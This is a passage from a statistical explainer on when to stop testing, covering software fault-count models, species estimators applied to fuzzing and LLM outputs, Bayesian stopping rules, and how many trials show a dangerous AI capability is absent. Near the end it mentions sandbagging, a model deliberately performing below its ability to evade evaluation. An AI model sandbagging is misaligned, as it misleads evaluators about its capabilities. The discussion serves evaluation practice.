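The remaining option is to keep testing until the curve visibly flattens, which is Jean's advice when the estimate is not finite and positive. This requires extra testing, and by the time the estimate is dependable, the team may have found most of the faults and have little left to decide. A team that refits the model every week and stops as soon as the estimated total looks stable will also sometimes stop when failures happen to be rare for a while, as it would have done after 14 failures of the aircraft system.

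*On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the estimates do not converge on the true parameters even if testing continues forever. A program has a finite number of faults, so the failure record eventually stops growing. By then every fault has been counted, but b remains uncertain, and so does a, the average total for programs of this kind.

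### Fitting the curve to an elicitation campaign

Evaluators who count abilities will usually have far fewer discoveries than a software team. The FrontierMath comparison by McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems. The calculation is the same for ten abilities as for ten faults, and a modest change in when they appeared can move the estimated total from 14 to infinity.

A fixed task suite caps the total at the number of tasks, but the estimate can then simply equal that cap. If a model has solved 10 of 40 tasks at a steady rate, the best estimate is that it will eventually solve all 40, which mostly reflects how many tasks somebody wrote. Records of new kinds of behaviour have no such cap.

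The total is harder to estimate when testing methods improve during a campaign. As staff get better at prompting, they may keep finding abilities at a steady rate even though fewer are left. Berchenko analyzed the case where testing effectiveness follows an unknown trend that the analyst must estimate from the same data. The trend can look like the first sign of depletion, which raises the number of discoveries needed from the order of N^(2/3) to N^(4/5). With 1,000 abilities to find, that is about 250 discoveries instead of 100, and few campaigns are likely to produce that many.

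The 60 per cent rule is also hard to apply to elicitation. Tandem had a library of tests to run and a planned number of hours, so its engineers could tell roughly how far along they were. An elicitation budget often reflects money or a deadline. Six million tokens is 60 per cent of a 10-million-token budget but only 12 per cent of the 50 million that the AI Security Institute allowed on some hacking tasks, where every model was still improving at the limit. An estimate that has held steady up to 6 million tokens may therefore still be early.

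Evaluators would do better to report the abilities they have found, a forecast of what the next round of similar effort will find, and an interval for the total, even if that interval has no upper limit. They can also count how many times each ability appears, which software teams cannot do for faults they have fixed. The number of abilities seen only once helps estimate how many have not been seen at all.

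## Estimating what is undiscovered without assuming a curve

Ecologists who survey the insects in a forest want to know how many species their traps missed. They usually estimate this from how often each species has been caught, without assuming a shape for the discovery curve. Species caught only once or twice are the best guide to the number missed because they were nearly missed themselves, while species caught hundreds of times give almost no information about it.

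The same method works for an AI model if each run counts as one catch. Suppose 1,000 runs with an unchanged set-up show 40 kinds of behaviour, of which 8 appear once and 4 appear twice. From these counts, we can estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind and put a lower bound on the total number of kinds.

### The chance of something new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the first of these estimates while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Of the 1,000 runs, 8 showed behaviour that no other run showed. The last run would have been a discovery only if it was one of these 8. If the order of the runs is arbitrary, the chance of a discovery on the next run is therefore about 8 in 1,000.

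The algebra is short. Suppose each run shows one kind of behaviour, runs are independent, and kind i appears with probability pᵢ. After n runs, kind i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected *discovery probability*, the chance that the next run shows an unseen kind, is the sum over all kinds

U(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

A kind appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Write f₁ for the number of kinds seen once. Its expected value divided by n is

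E(f₁)/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent, so f₁/n is a good estimate of U(n). The argument holds regardless of how many kinds there are or how common each one is.

In the example, the estimated discovery probability is 0.008, so the evaluator should expect to wait about 125 runs for the next new behaviour. The standard error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 0.004, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. The estimate is rough, but it has the right order of magnitude.

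### A lower bound on the total

The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the total also uses f₂. Suppose first that the rare kinds are equally common and each appears λ times on average in n runs. By the Poisson formula, the chances of zero, one and two appearances are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. The square of the second, divided by twice the third, equals the first. The number of unseen kinds, f₀, should therefore be about

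f₀ ≈ f₁²/(2f₂)

In the example this is 64/8, or 8, which makes the total 48. If the kinds are not equally common, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the formula underestimates on average. Chao's estimate is therefore a lower bound on average, but a single estimate can still exceed the true total by chance.

The bound is also much more sensitive to chance than the discovery probability is. If one of the four kinds seen twice had appeared only once, the discovery probability would have risen from 0.008 to 0.009, but the estimated number of unseen kinds would have risen from 8 to 13.5.

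A larger problem is that very rare kinds of behaviour, like very rare faults, hardly ever appear in the record. Another 1,000 such kinds, each with a chance of one in 10 million per run, would add 1,000 to the true total but only 0.0001 to the true discovery probability. The next run can therefore be predicted well, but the total cannot, because each kind adds one to it however rare it is.

### How far ahead one can predict

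Forecasts for a longer stretch of testing fall between these two cases. A common formula for the number of new kinds in the next m runs is approximately

f₀(1 − e^(−mf₁/(nf₀)))

This is the Goel–Okumoto curve again, so predicting further ahead requires assuming a shape. The table applies the formula to the example with Chao's 8 unseen kinds and with 80, keeping the discovery probability at 0.008.

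| Further runs | New kinds if 8 are unseen | New kinds if 80 are unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 50.6 |

Ecologists usually extrapolate no further than double the sample. In 2016, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu proved that better estimators can extrapolate from n observations to a sample about ln n times as large, and that no estimator can reliably go much further without further assumptions. Since ln n is about 7 for 1,000 runs and about 14 for a million, collecting a thousand times as much data only doubles the multiple.

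### Program paths as species

Böhme (2018) brought these estimators into software testing in *STADS* (software testing and analysis as discovery of species). The paper applies them to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates millions of inputs and feeds them to the software under test. Each input is a catch, and its species is the path it takes through the code. Paths are more useful than faults for this purpose because a fuzzer finds thousands of paths but may find no faults.

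The discovery probability gives an upper bound on the risk of stopping. If no input has yet caused an error, the first one that does will also reveal something new, so the chance of an error on the next input cannot exceed the discovery probability. This bound applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the testers can recognise.

An old objection to any such inference is that a program can work on one input and fail on the next, whereas an engineer can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme replies that the estimators need tests drawn independently from an unchanging distribution, but do not need smoothness.

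In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image library for a week:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Estimated wait for the next | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated total | 6,370 | 5,200 |

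The counts of rare paths correctly showed that progress was slowing down, whereas the time since the last discovery alone would have suggested that it was speeding up. The estimates of the total were less accurate. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths and seemed to have nearly finished, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. A burst of discoveries between the fifth and seventh hours may explain the first error, because AFL would have had little time to see many of those paths again.

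Böhme then ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. For four of them, the average estimate of the total came within 10 per cent of the true value within 12 hours, and for the other two it took 48. But the "true value" was the same estimator's result at 100 hours, so the error was bound to shrink by the end. Results from an XML parser provide a more independent check. After 48 hours, its campaigns had found 6,672 paths on average, and the estimated total was roughly 9,900. By 800 hours they had found 10,846, so the estimate was correct as a lower bound but too low as a forecast.

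From the eighteenth hour onwards, the forecasts made up to four hours ahead were within 2 per cent of the actual number of paths found. By then most of the counts were growing so slowly that a forecast of no growth would often have been close too.

### Tests that adapt to their results

AFL breaks the assumption of an unchanging distribution. When an input finds a new path, AFL keeps that input and generates variations of it, which makes neighbouring paths easier to reach. In one of the ten campaigns on the image library, the number of paths found stayed around 2,000 for about 65 hours and then jumped to 2,500. Böhme called the resulting error *adaptive bias* and expected it to fade as discoveries became rarer.

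In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the ordinary estimators substantially underestimate the risk when a fuzzer adapts to its results, because the chance of finding a given error rises during the campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. They proposed new estimators to correct this bias.

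The totals are harder to check, because no general method can determine which parts of a program are reachable (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023, *Reachable Coverage*). Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that existing estimators tend to give totals that are too low. A proposed remedy is to wait until as many elements have been seen twice as once, and they plan to test it on artificial programs whose true totals are known.

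Discoveries that arrive together cause an error in the opposite direction. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a rarely visited section. The hundredth input enters it and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code at once. Dividing the 1,021 pieces now seen once by 100 inputs gives a probability of 10.2, above the maximum of 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was about one-fifth of the usual estimator's.

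Both problems apply to AI evaluations. If staff rewrite the prompt after each success, an estimate based on all the runs may be too low. They could set aside a batch of runs with a fixed prompt and estimate from that batch alone. If one run can show several behaviours, they should count runs rather than behaviours. If the 8 behaviours in the first example had come from only 3 runs, the estimated chance that the next run shows anything new would be 0.003.

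### How many theorems a language model knows

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to language models. Its method, KnowSum, has five steps: ask a model the same question many times, remove invalid answers, merge different names for the same item, count how often each item appears, and estimate how many items would appear with more repetitions.

In the main experiment, nine models were asked 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, including rare ones. A name counted if it appeared on Wikipedia or in one of two mathematical databases, and two names counted as the same theorem if they led to the same page. There were also 3,000 requests for 50 human diseases, with the answers checked against a standard list. The estimated totals are for a sample 101 times as large as the one taken.

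| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
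| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

Li and colleagues concluded that language models typically output only 20 to 50 per cent of the knowledge they contain, and that including an estimate of the rest can change the models' ranking. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, for example, but had a lower estimated total.

In a further experiment, models searched for medical papers and answered 340 biomedical questions. The items counted were the subject keywords of the relevant papers. The searches had revealed about 25 per cent of the estimated total, and the answers about 12 per cent. In another experiment, models suggested uses for language models, or dream jobs for a language model, 1,000 times each. Most had produced about 23 per cent of their estimated range of ideas.

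To validate the method, the researchers used a half, a third or a quarter of the responses to predict how many new items the rest contained, and repeated this with 100 random shuffles. The predictions closely matched the actual counts. This is good evidence for forecasts of up to three times the original sample, but the published totals extrapolate to 100 times. With 600,000 theorem names requested, ln n is about 13, so the totals are also far outside the range in which Orlitsky and colleagues showed that reliable estimates are possible.

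At that distance, small changes in the counts can change the estimate a lot. The formula adds up the numbers of items seen once, twice and so on up to k times, with weights that alternate in sign. For k = 8, which the researchers used for both ChatGPT models, the first four weights are about 7.7, −26, 52 and −65. If a single theorem had appeared four times instead of three, the estimated total would have been about 118 lower, a change nearly as large as ChatGPT-4o's lead of 125 over ChatGPT-3.5.

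The researchers chose to look 100 times ahead partly because the estimates levelled off at about 80 times. But for a fixed k, the weights approach constants as the distance grows, so the estimate would level off whatever the data.

The choice of k can determine the result. If every item had appeared exactly once, the formula would multiply the number seen by 6.8 for k = 6, 8.7 for k = 8 and 10.5 for k = 10. In the question-answering test, the published totals are 6.7 to 6.8 times the number seen for the two models with k = 6, 7.4 to 8.6 times for the six with k = 8, and 10.5 times for the one with k = 10.

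Some of the totals also contradict each other. Mistral's estimated total for diseases of particular parts of the body is 1,723, which is more than its total for all diseases. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini have higher totals for theorems alone than for a broader category that includes theorems, laws and formulas.

Even a perfect estimate would not measure everything a model knows. It is hard to believe that Llama 3 3B, a very small model, knows six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's sample seems to have been smaller, since its most common theorems appear about 5,000 times each, compared with about 30,000 for ChatGPT-4o's. Some models also gave nearly the same list every time; DeepSeek-V3 named the Pythagorean theorem in 29,999 of 30,000 responses. A model that always lists the most famous theorems will get a low total, even if it could state or prove many others when asked.

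KnowSum measures the knowledge that repeated sampling from one distribution of prompts can reach. Clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total for the same model. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that naming a theorem is much easier than understanding it. Evaluators can most dependably use KnowSum to forecast how many new items the next batch of similar runs will produce. It cannot count abilities that appear only with a different way of eliciting them, because their probability under the current one may be zero.

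## Bayesian models and stopping on a posterior probability

If a test finds ten faults in 100 hours, the estimated total can be 14 or infinite, depending on when the faults appeared. Engineers would reject the infinite estimate because they know roughly how many faults to expect in a program of a given size. A Bayesian model uses this knowledge. The team describes its beliefs before the test as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the test record to get the *posterior*, which describes its beliefs after the test. The team can then use the posterior to calculate the probability that no faults remain, and stop testing when that probability is high enough. When the test record is short, the result depends heavily on the prior.

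### Repairs with uncertain effects

In *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, Littlewood and Verrall (1973) dropped the assumption that every repair improves a program by the same amount. Their only data are the program's running times between failures. They treat the failure rate after each repair as a new random draw from a gamma distribution. For the rate before the i-th failure, this distribution has shape α and mean α/ψ(i), where ψ(i) increases with i. The rate therefore tends to fall from one repair to the next, but any single repair may raise it.

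Suppose α is 1 and ψ(i) is 10i hours. The average rate is 0.1 failures per hour at the start and 0.05 after the first repair, but the chance that this repair made the program worse is one in three. At the tenth repair the average falls only from 0.01 to 0.009, and the chance that the repair made the program worse is 48 per cent. Few programmers would accept that nearly half of their late repairs do harm. A larger α makes the rates less erratic.

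Averaging over the uncertain rate gives the chance that the program runs for a further t hours without failing:

P(Tᵢ > t) = (ψ(i) / (ψ(i) + t))^α

*Bayesian Inference for Littlewood-Verrall Reliability Model* derives the corresponding failure rate, α/(ψ(i) + t), which falls as the program runs without a failure. With α = 1 and ψ(i) = 100 hours, the rate halves after 100 hours without a failure. The program has not changed in that time, but the team has more reason to think that the last repair was good.

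The model does not include a total number of faults, so a team can use it to estimate reliability but not the number of faults remaining. Littlewood and Sofer report that one of them saw no loss in this because reliability seemed to be the only measure of interest.

### The simplest case in full

Keeping a total requires a prior for it. Suppose the team knows b, perhaps from an earlier release, and has tested for an effort T. Each fault then had the chance

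F = 1 − e^(−bT)

of coming to light. If the team also knew a, the expected total, the number of faults found would tell it nothing about the number left. With a = 20 and F = 0.75, it should expect 5 residual faults whether the testers have found 3 or 30. The two numbers are independent, for the same reason that the counts from different weeks are.

In practice a is uncertain, and the number found is evidence about it. A convenient prior for a is the gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, whose average is α/β. It amounts to the record of an imaginary earlier test in which α faults turned up in β of a complete search. The likelihood of finding n faults is proportional to a^n · e^(−aF), and multiplying it by the prior gives

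a^(α−1) · e^(−βa) · a^n · e^(−aF) = a^(α+n−1) · e^(−(β+F)a)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape α + n and rate β + F. For any given a, the number of residual faults is Poisson with mean a(1 − F). Averaging over the posterior gives

expected residual faults = (α + n)(1 − F) / (β + F)

chance that none remain = ((β + F) / (β + 1))^(α+n)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the prior is vague and has an average of 10 faults. If the testers have found 3 faults and F is 0.75, the expected number left is 4 × 0.25 / 0.85, or about 1.2. The chance that none remain is (0.85/1.1)⁴, or about 36 per cent.

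The next table gives this chance for other priors and other values of F, always with three faults found.

| Belief about the total before the test | α | β | F = 0.5 | F = 0.75 | F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10, very unsure | 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 36% | 68% |
| About 100, very unsure | 1 | 0.01 | 7% | 32% | 66% |
| About 10, fairly sure | 10 | 1 | 2% | 18% | 51% |
| About 1, fairly sure | 10 | 10 | 55% | 74% | 89% |

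If a team is very unsure of the total number of faults, its prior guess has little effect on the posterior probability. Raising the guess from 10 to 100 lowers the probability only from 36 to 32 per cent. When a team is fairly sure of the total, the posterior largely reflects its prior, so two such teams with different priors could observe the same three faults and calculate probabilities of 18 and 74 per cent.

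With a vague prior, F matters most, and F depends on b. Halving b lowers F from 0.75 to 0.5 and the chance that no faults remain from 36 to 9 per cent. A team that considered the two values of b equally likely beforehand and knew only the final count would put that chance at 21 per cent.

Most teams do not know b, and the usual approach is to put priors on both parameters. *Bayesian Nonparametric Poisson Process* cites Kuo and Yang's work of 1996 as an example, and notes that such models are simple to understand and fit. The posterior then has no convenient formula, so analysts draw random samples from it. *Computational approaches to Bayesian inference for software reliability* (1994) developed one way of doing this, *Gibbs sampling*, for the Jelinski–Moranda, Littlewood–Verrall and Poisson-process models. The computer draws each unknown quantity in turn, using the current values of the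 others. For the Goel–Okumoto model, with a gamma prior for b as well, one round can go like this:

1. Draw the number of residual faults, R, from a Poisson distribution with mean a · e^(−bT).
2. Draw a from a gamma distribution with shape α + n + R and rate β + 1.
3. Draw b from a gamma distribution with shape c + n and rate d + t₁ + … + tₙ + RT, where c and d are the shape and rate of the prior for b.

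After a warm-up, the share of rounds in which R is zero estimates the probability that no fault remains. The method also works for the record of ten faults, for which the likelihood estimate of the total was infinite, but the upper limit on the total then comes from the prior because the data do not provide one. Like a likelihood interval, the posterior is calculated on the assumption that the curve is correct.

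### Stopping on a probability

The obvious rule is to stop testing when the probability that no fault remains passes a set level, such as 95 per cent. In the example with three faults, reaching 95 per cent requires F to rise to 0.986 with no further faults found. The test would have to run about 3.1 times as long as it took for F to reach 0.75.

The rule is impractical for a large program. Tandem tested its first release for 10,000 hours. With the same prior and b at 0.00014 per hour, roughly the value that fits that release, a team that eventually found 133 faults would need about 55,500 hours of testing to reach a posterior probability of 95 per cent.

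A team can instead stop when it is confident that the failure intensity is below a target. The Goel–Okumoto intensity is ab · e^(−bT), so if b is known, the posterior for a gives the probability that the intensity is below the target. Suppose the three faults were found in 100 hours of testing, F is 0.75, and the target is one new fault per 100 hours.

| | After 100 hours | After 200 hours, nothing more found |
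|---|---|---|
| Chance that no fault remains | 36% | 79% |
| Chance that the intensity is below target | 23% | 99.8% |

A 95 per cent rule would end the test by 200 hours if it applied to failure intensity, but not if it applied to residual faults. A user who cares about how often the program fails would probably prefer the intensity rule, but that rule is less reassuring where a single failure could be a disaster.

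Littlewood and Sofer worked out both kinds of probability for a Bayesian version of the Jelinski–Moranda model. They define the target as a probability of running without failure for a given time, such as 99 per cent for 10 hours, and calculate the posterior probability that the program has met it. They also estimate how many more repairs the program needs by calculating its predicted reliability after one more repair, then after two, and so on until the prediction meets the target.

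Littlewood and Sofer tested the Bayesian model on failure records that Musa had collected. For one system, the maximum likelihood estimate after each failure from the 25th to the 38th was that no faults remained, yet the program kept failing. A team relying on that estimate would have stopped testing 13 failures too early. The probabilities that the Bayesian model gave for the program being free of faults were appreciable but well short of certainty, so a strict enough stopping rule would have kept the test going. The model predicted better than the original on every record they analysed but was still too optimistic, which they attributed to the assumption that all faults are equally large. In the abstract of the journal version, however, they call the Bayesian model only "sometimes" an improvement.

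Checking the posterior every week does not bias it. As Pilditch (2026) explains in *Knowing When to Stop*, a posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood, so it stays valid whatever rule ended the test. If the programs a team tests vary as its prior describes, then in the long run at least 95 per cent of those it releases under a 95 per cent rule will have no residual faults. If the prior is too optimistic, the share will be lower, and the test records may not show this before customers find the remaining faults.

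How high to set the level depends on what a missed fault costs, which rules based on expected cost take into account explicitly.

### Tests that find nothing

If the testers find no faults, then with α = 1, β = 0.1 and F = 0.75, the probability that the program has none rises from 9 per cent before the test to 77 per cent after it. But if the true b were a hundred times smaller, F would be about 0.014 and the probability would rise only to 10 per cent. With no discovery times from which to estimate b, the team cannot tell whether the program has no faults or the test was poor at finding them.

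Littlewood and Strigini (1993) avoided the problem by leaving faults out and reasoning about the failure rate λ itself. If λ has a gamma prior with shape α and rate β, and the program fails x times in t₀ hours, the chance that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

R(t) = ((β + t₀) / (β + t₀ + t))^(α+x)

They wanted to know what a tester with no prior opinion could conclude when x is zero. Making α and β vanishingly small, a common way to represent ignorance, gives a posterior that is useless for prediction in exactly this case. They therefore used a prior in which every failure rate is equally likely. The formula then reduces to

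R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after any period without failure, a tester with this prior should give the program an even chance of running for as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving the next 9,000 is one in ten. Some aircraft systems are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To reach even a median time to failure of a billion hours, one copy of the software would have to run without failure for about 114,000 years.

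A tester who starts with a confident prior may gain little more confidence from the test. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours, that the median time to failure is a million hours. In one solution, with α = 0.11 and β = 837.2, the tester gives the program a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving a million hours before the test and 50 per cent after it. In another, with α = 0.5, the chance rises from 49.9 to 50 per cent.

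The prior would have to be based on evidence, perhaps the developer's record. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in each of n projects, and nothing else is known about it. The probability that the next project succeeds is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. This is far too low to support a claim of ultra-high reliability, and the calculation assumes that the new project is like the old ones.

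When such a test reveals a fault, developers of safety-critical software commonly have to find and remove it, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) point out in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. The repaired program is a new one, so the team must decide how much of the earlier testing still counts. A cautious team could assume that the repair did not improve reliability and keep the failure in the record (x = 1). Under the flat prior, the team would then need about 2,400 hours of testing in total, instead of 1,000, for the program to have an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure.

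In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the view of many later writers that their 1993 paper had set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limits depend on how much testing a team can do, and cheap computers now make far more simulated testing possible. But as the amount of testing grows, other doubts begin to dominate, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the checking program recognises a wrong answer. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor designed 20 years earlier.

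### Concluding that an AI model lacks an ability

The arithmetic of failure-free running applies directly to an AI model that keeps failing at a dangerous task. Attempts take the place of hours, and a success by the model takes the place of a software failure. Starting from a flat prior, an evaluator would need to see about 19,000 failed attempts and no successes to be 95 per cent sure that the model would fail at each of the next 1,000 attempts.

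*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the question as a hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀, runs n independent trials, counts the successes and tests whether the true success rate is below p₀. A capability can therefore count as absent even if its true success rate is above zero.

If all n trials fail, the evaluator can reject a success rate of p₀ or more at the 5 per cent level once (1 − p₀)^n is at most 0.05. This takes 299 trials for a threshold of 1 per cent and about 3,000 for 0.1 per cent. If one trial succeeds, the 1 per cent threshold takes 473 trials. Fifty failures in a row rule out only rates above about 6 per cent. A Bayesian with a flat prior would get almost the same numbers, needing 298 failures instead of 299 for the 1 per cent threshold.

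The test can also fail a safe model. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the 1 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one success in 299 trials is still about one in four. A fixed test that passes such a model 95 per cent of the time needs 628 trials and must allow up to two successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential version needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. It uses the *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares how well two success rates explain the results and stops when one explains them sufficiently better. In the example, the rates could be 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, with the test ending at odds of 19 to 1. Each failure shifts the odds slightly towards the lower rate, so 326 failures in a row would end the test. One success would add about 254 trials. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, the test takes about 390 trials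 on average, 38 per cent fewer than 628.

An evaluator who tests for many dangerous abilities needs a stricter level for each test, because more tests mean more chances of a false reassurance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent level by the number of abilities, so an evaluator testing for 20 needs 597 failures for each instead of 299. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked an ability were based on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

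AISI's stopping package, optstop, instead uses rules that stop testing when an estimate is precise, which Pilditch distinguishes from rules that stop when the evidence favours one hypothesis. By default, it stops when the 97 per cent *credible interval*, the range that contains the score with that posterior probability, is less than 5 percentage points wide. It also stops if the interval is still wider but has almost stopped shrinking. It applies these rules separately to repeated runs of one task and to a whole group of tasks.

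Pilditch tried optstop on three types of score at three levels of performance, usually with 200 tasks and ten runs of each. Stopping early saved 81 per cent of the planned runs on average. The scores at the early stop differed from the scores from all the planned runs by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

This is good evidence that optstop can measure an ordinary score with few trials, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when successes are rare. When the estimated success rate falls below 1 per cent, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so the actual interval must be narrower than 1 point. The main trials never triggered this guard, because the lowest success rate was about 5 per cent. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65 per cent. Without the guard, testing stopped after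 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7 per cent, while with it, testing continued for 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8 per cent.

In that experiment, however, the guard was set to come on below 10 per cent, rather than the default 1 per cent. An estimate of 2.7 per cent is above the default, so at that setting the guard might have stayed off and the test might have ended early. The prior is centred on a success rate of 50 per cent, which probably raised the estimate. The model for pass-or-fail tasks also doesn't allow success rates below 0.25 per cent, so an evaluator could not use its posterior to show that a rate is below 0.1 per cent.

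Both methods require that the trials represent what the evaluator wants to know about. Ten runs of one task are less informative than one run of each of ten tasks, and Pilditch acknowledges that treating repeated runs as interchangeable can exaggerate the amount of data. Barnett and Thiergart add that a score on a standard set of questions predicts the score on more questions from the same set, but that real tasks do not come from such a set.

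### Methods nobody has tried

Repeating a test with a poor prompt provides little evidence about how a model would perform with a better one. Let p be the model's success rate with the prompt and tools in the test, and q its success rate with a better, untested scaffold. After 299 failures, the likelihood is (1 − p)^299, which does not depend on q. If the prior treats p and q as independent, the posterior for q is the same as its prior. An evaluator with this prior who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that a better scaffold would work should still see a 10 per cent chance after any number of failures.

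The gamma–Poisson formula gives the same result when the unknown is a number of abilities. For abilities that the current method cannot bring out, b is zero, so F is zero and none have been found. The expected number remaining is then α/β, the prior mean.

The two rates may be linked. A model that fails at every step of a task is less likely to succeed with a better scaffold than one that nearly finishes. But the strength of that link is a judgement about elicitation, and repeating the same prompt provides no evidence for it. Thousands more runs of GPT-4 Turbo's first buffer-overflow test would have measured its 5 per cent more precisely, but would not have predicted the 71 per cent that followed. Pilditch likewise describes a stop for one model, task and style of prompt as a precise statement about that configuration.

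Evaluators could treat each method as a trial. If they have tried ten substantially different scaffolds and none has helped, the formula for development projects gives a 92 per cent chance that the next will not help either. This assumes that the next scaffold is like the previous ten, which is doubtful if someone has just had a better idea.

AISI's template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious harm therefore requires both test results and an explanation of why the evaluation was sufficient, such as evidence that the testers followed best practice against weak elicitation and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI considers the argument sound for models with low enough capability, but advises less confidence in it as results approach the level at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

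## The release time that minimises expected cost

A rule that stops testing at a 95 per cent probability of having no faults left does not account for the cost of testing or of a missed fault. *Optimum Release Time for Software Systems Based on Reliability and Cost Criteria* (Okumoto and Goel, 1980) includes both costs in one formula. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, credit Okumoto and Goel as the first to solve the software release problem this way.

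### The formula

Fixing a fault costs c₁ during testing and c₂ after release, and each unit of testing effort costs c₃. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, cite work by Barry Boehm which found that c₂ is usually about ten times c₁. If the team stops at effort t, the testers should have found m(t) faults, and users will find the other a − m(t) if they keep the software long enough. The expected cost is

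C(t) = c₁m(t) + c₂(a − m(t)) + c₃t

Every fault costs at least c₁, whoever finds it, so this is the same as

C(t) = c₁a + (c₂ − c₁)(a − m(t)) + c₃t

Only the last two terms depend on t. One more unit of testing costs c₃ and finds λ(t) faults on average, each of which saves c₂ − c₁. Testing is worth continuing while the saving exceeds the cost. In the Goel–Okumoto model the intensity falls steadily, so the expected cost is lowest when the two are equal:

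ab · e^(−bt) = c₃/(c₂ − c₁)

t* = (1/b) ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

If ab is no greater than c₃/(c₂ − c₁), even the first hour of testing costs more than it saves, and the cheapest policy is to release the program untested. This conclusion depends on the curve being concave. On a delayed S-shaped curve, the intensity starts at zero, so later hours of testing may be worth their cost even though the first hour is not.

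The number of faults left at t* is the intensity divided by b:

a − m(t*) = c₃/(b(c₂ − c₁))

The number of faults remaining at the optimal release time does not depend on the total a, so a team whose program starts with more faults should test for longer but stop with the same number remaining. *Optimal Release Problems Based on Software Reliability Growth Models* (Yamada and Osaki, 1989) derives the same number for the Jelinski–Moranda model, apart from rounding to a whole fault. Under that model, the team stops when the testing needed to find the next fault would cost more, on average, than finding it would save.

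### Tandem's first release

The curve fitted to Tandem's first release has a = 133 and b = 0.0001394 per hour. Wood published no costs, so take an hour of testing as the unit of money (c₃ = 1) and suppose that a fault costs 1,000 units more to fix after release. Then

t* = ln(133 × 0.0001394 × 1,000) / 0.0001394 ≈ 20,900 hours

and the number of faults left is 1/0.1394, or about 7. The table leaves out c₁a, which is the same whenever the team stops.

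| Test hours | Faults left | Cost of testing | Extra cost of field faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 0 | 133,000 | 133,000 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 10,000 | 33,000 | 43,000 |
| 15,000 | 16.4 | 15,000 | 16,400 | 31,400 |
| 20,900 | 7.2 | 20,900 | 7,200 | 28,100 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| 37,500 | 0.7 | 37,500 | 700 | 38,200 |

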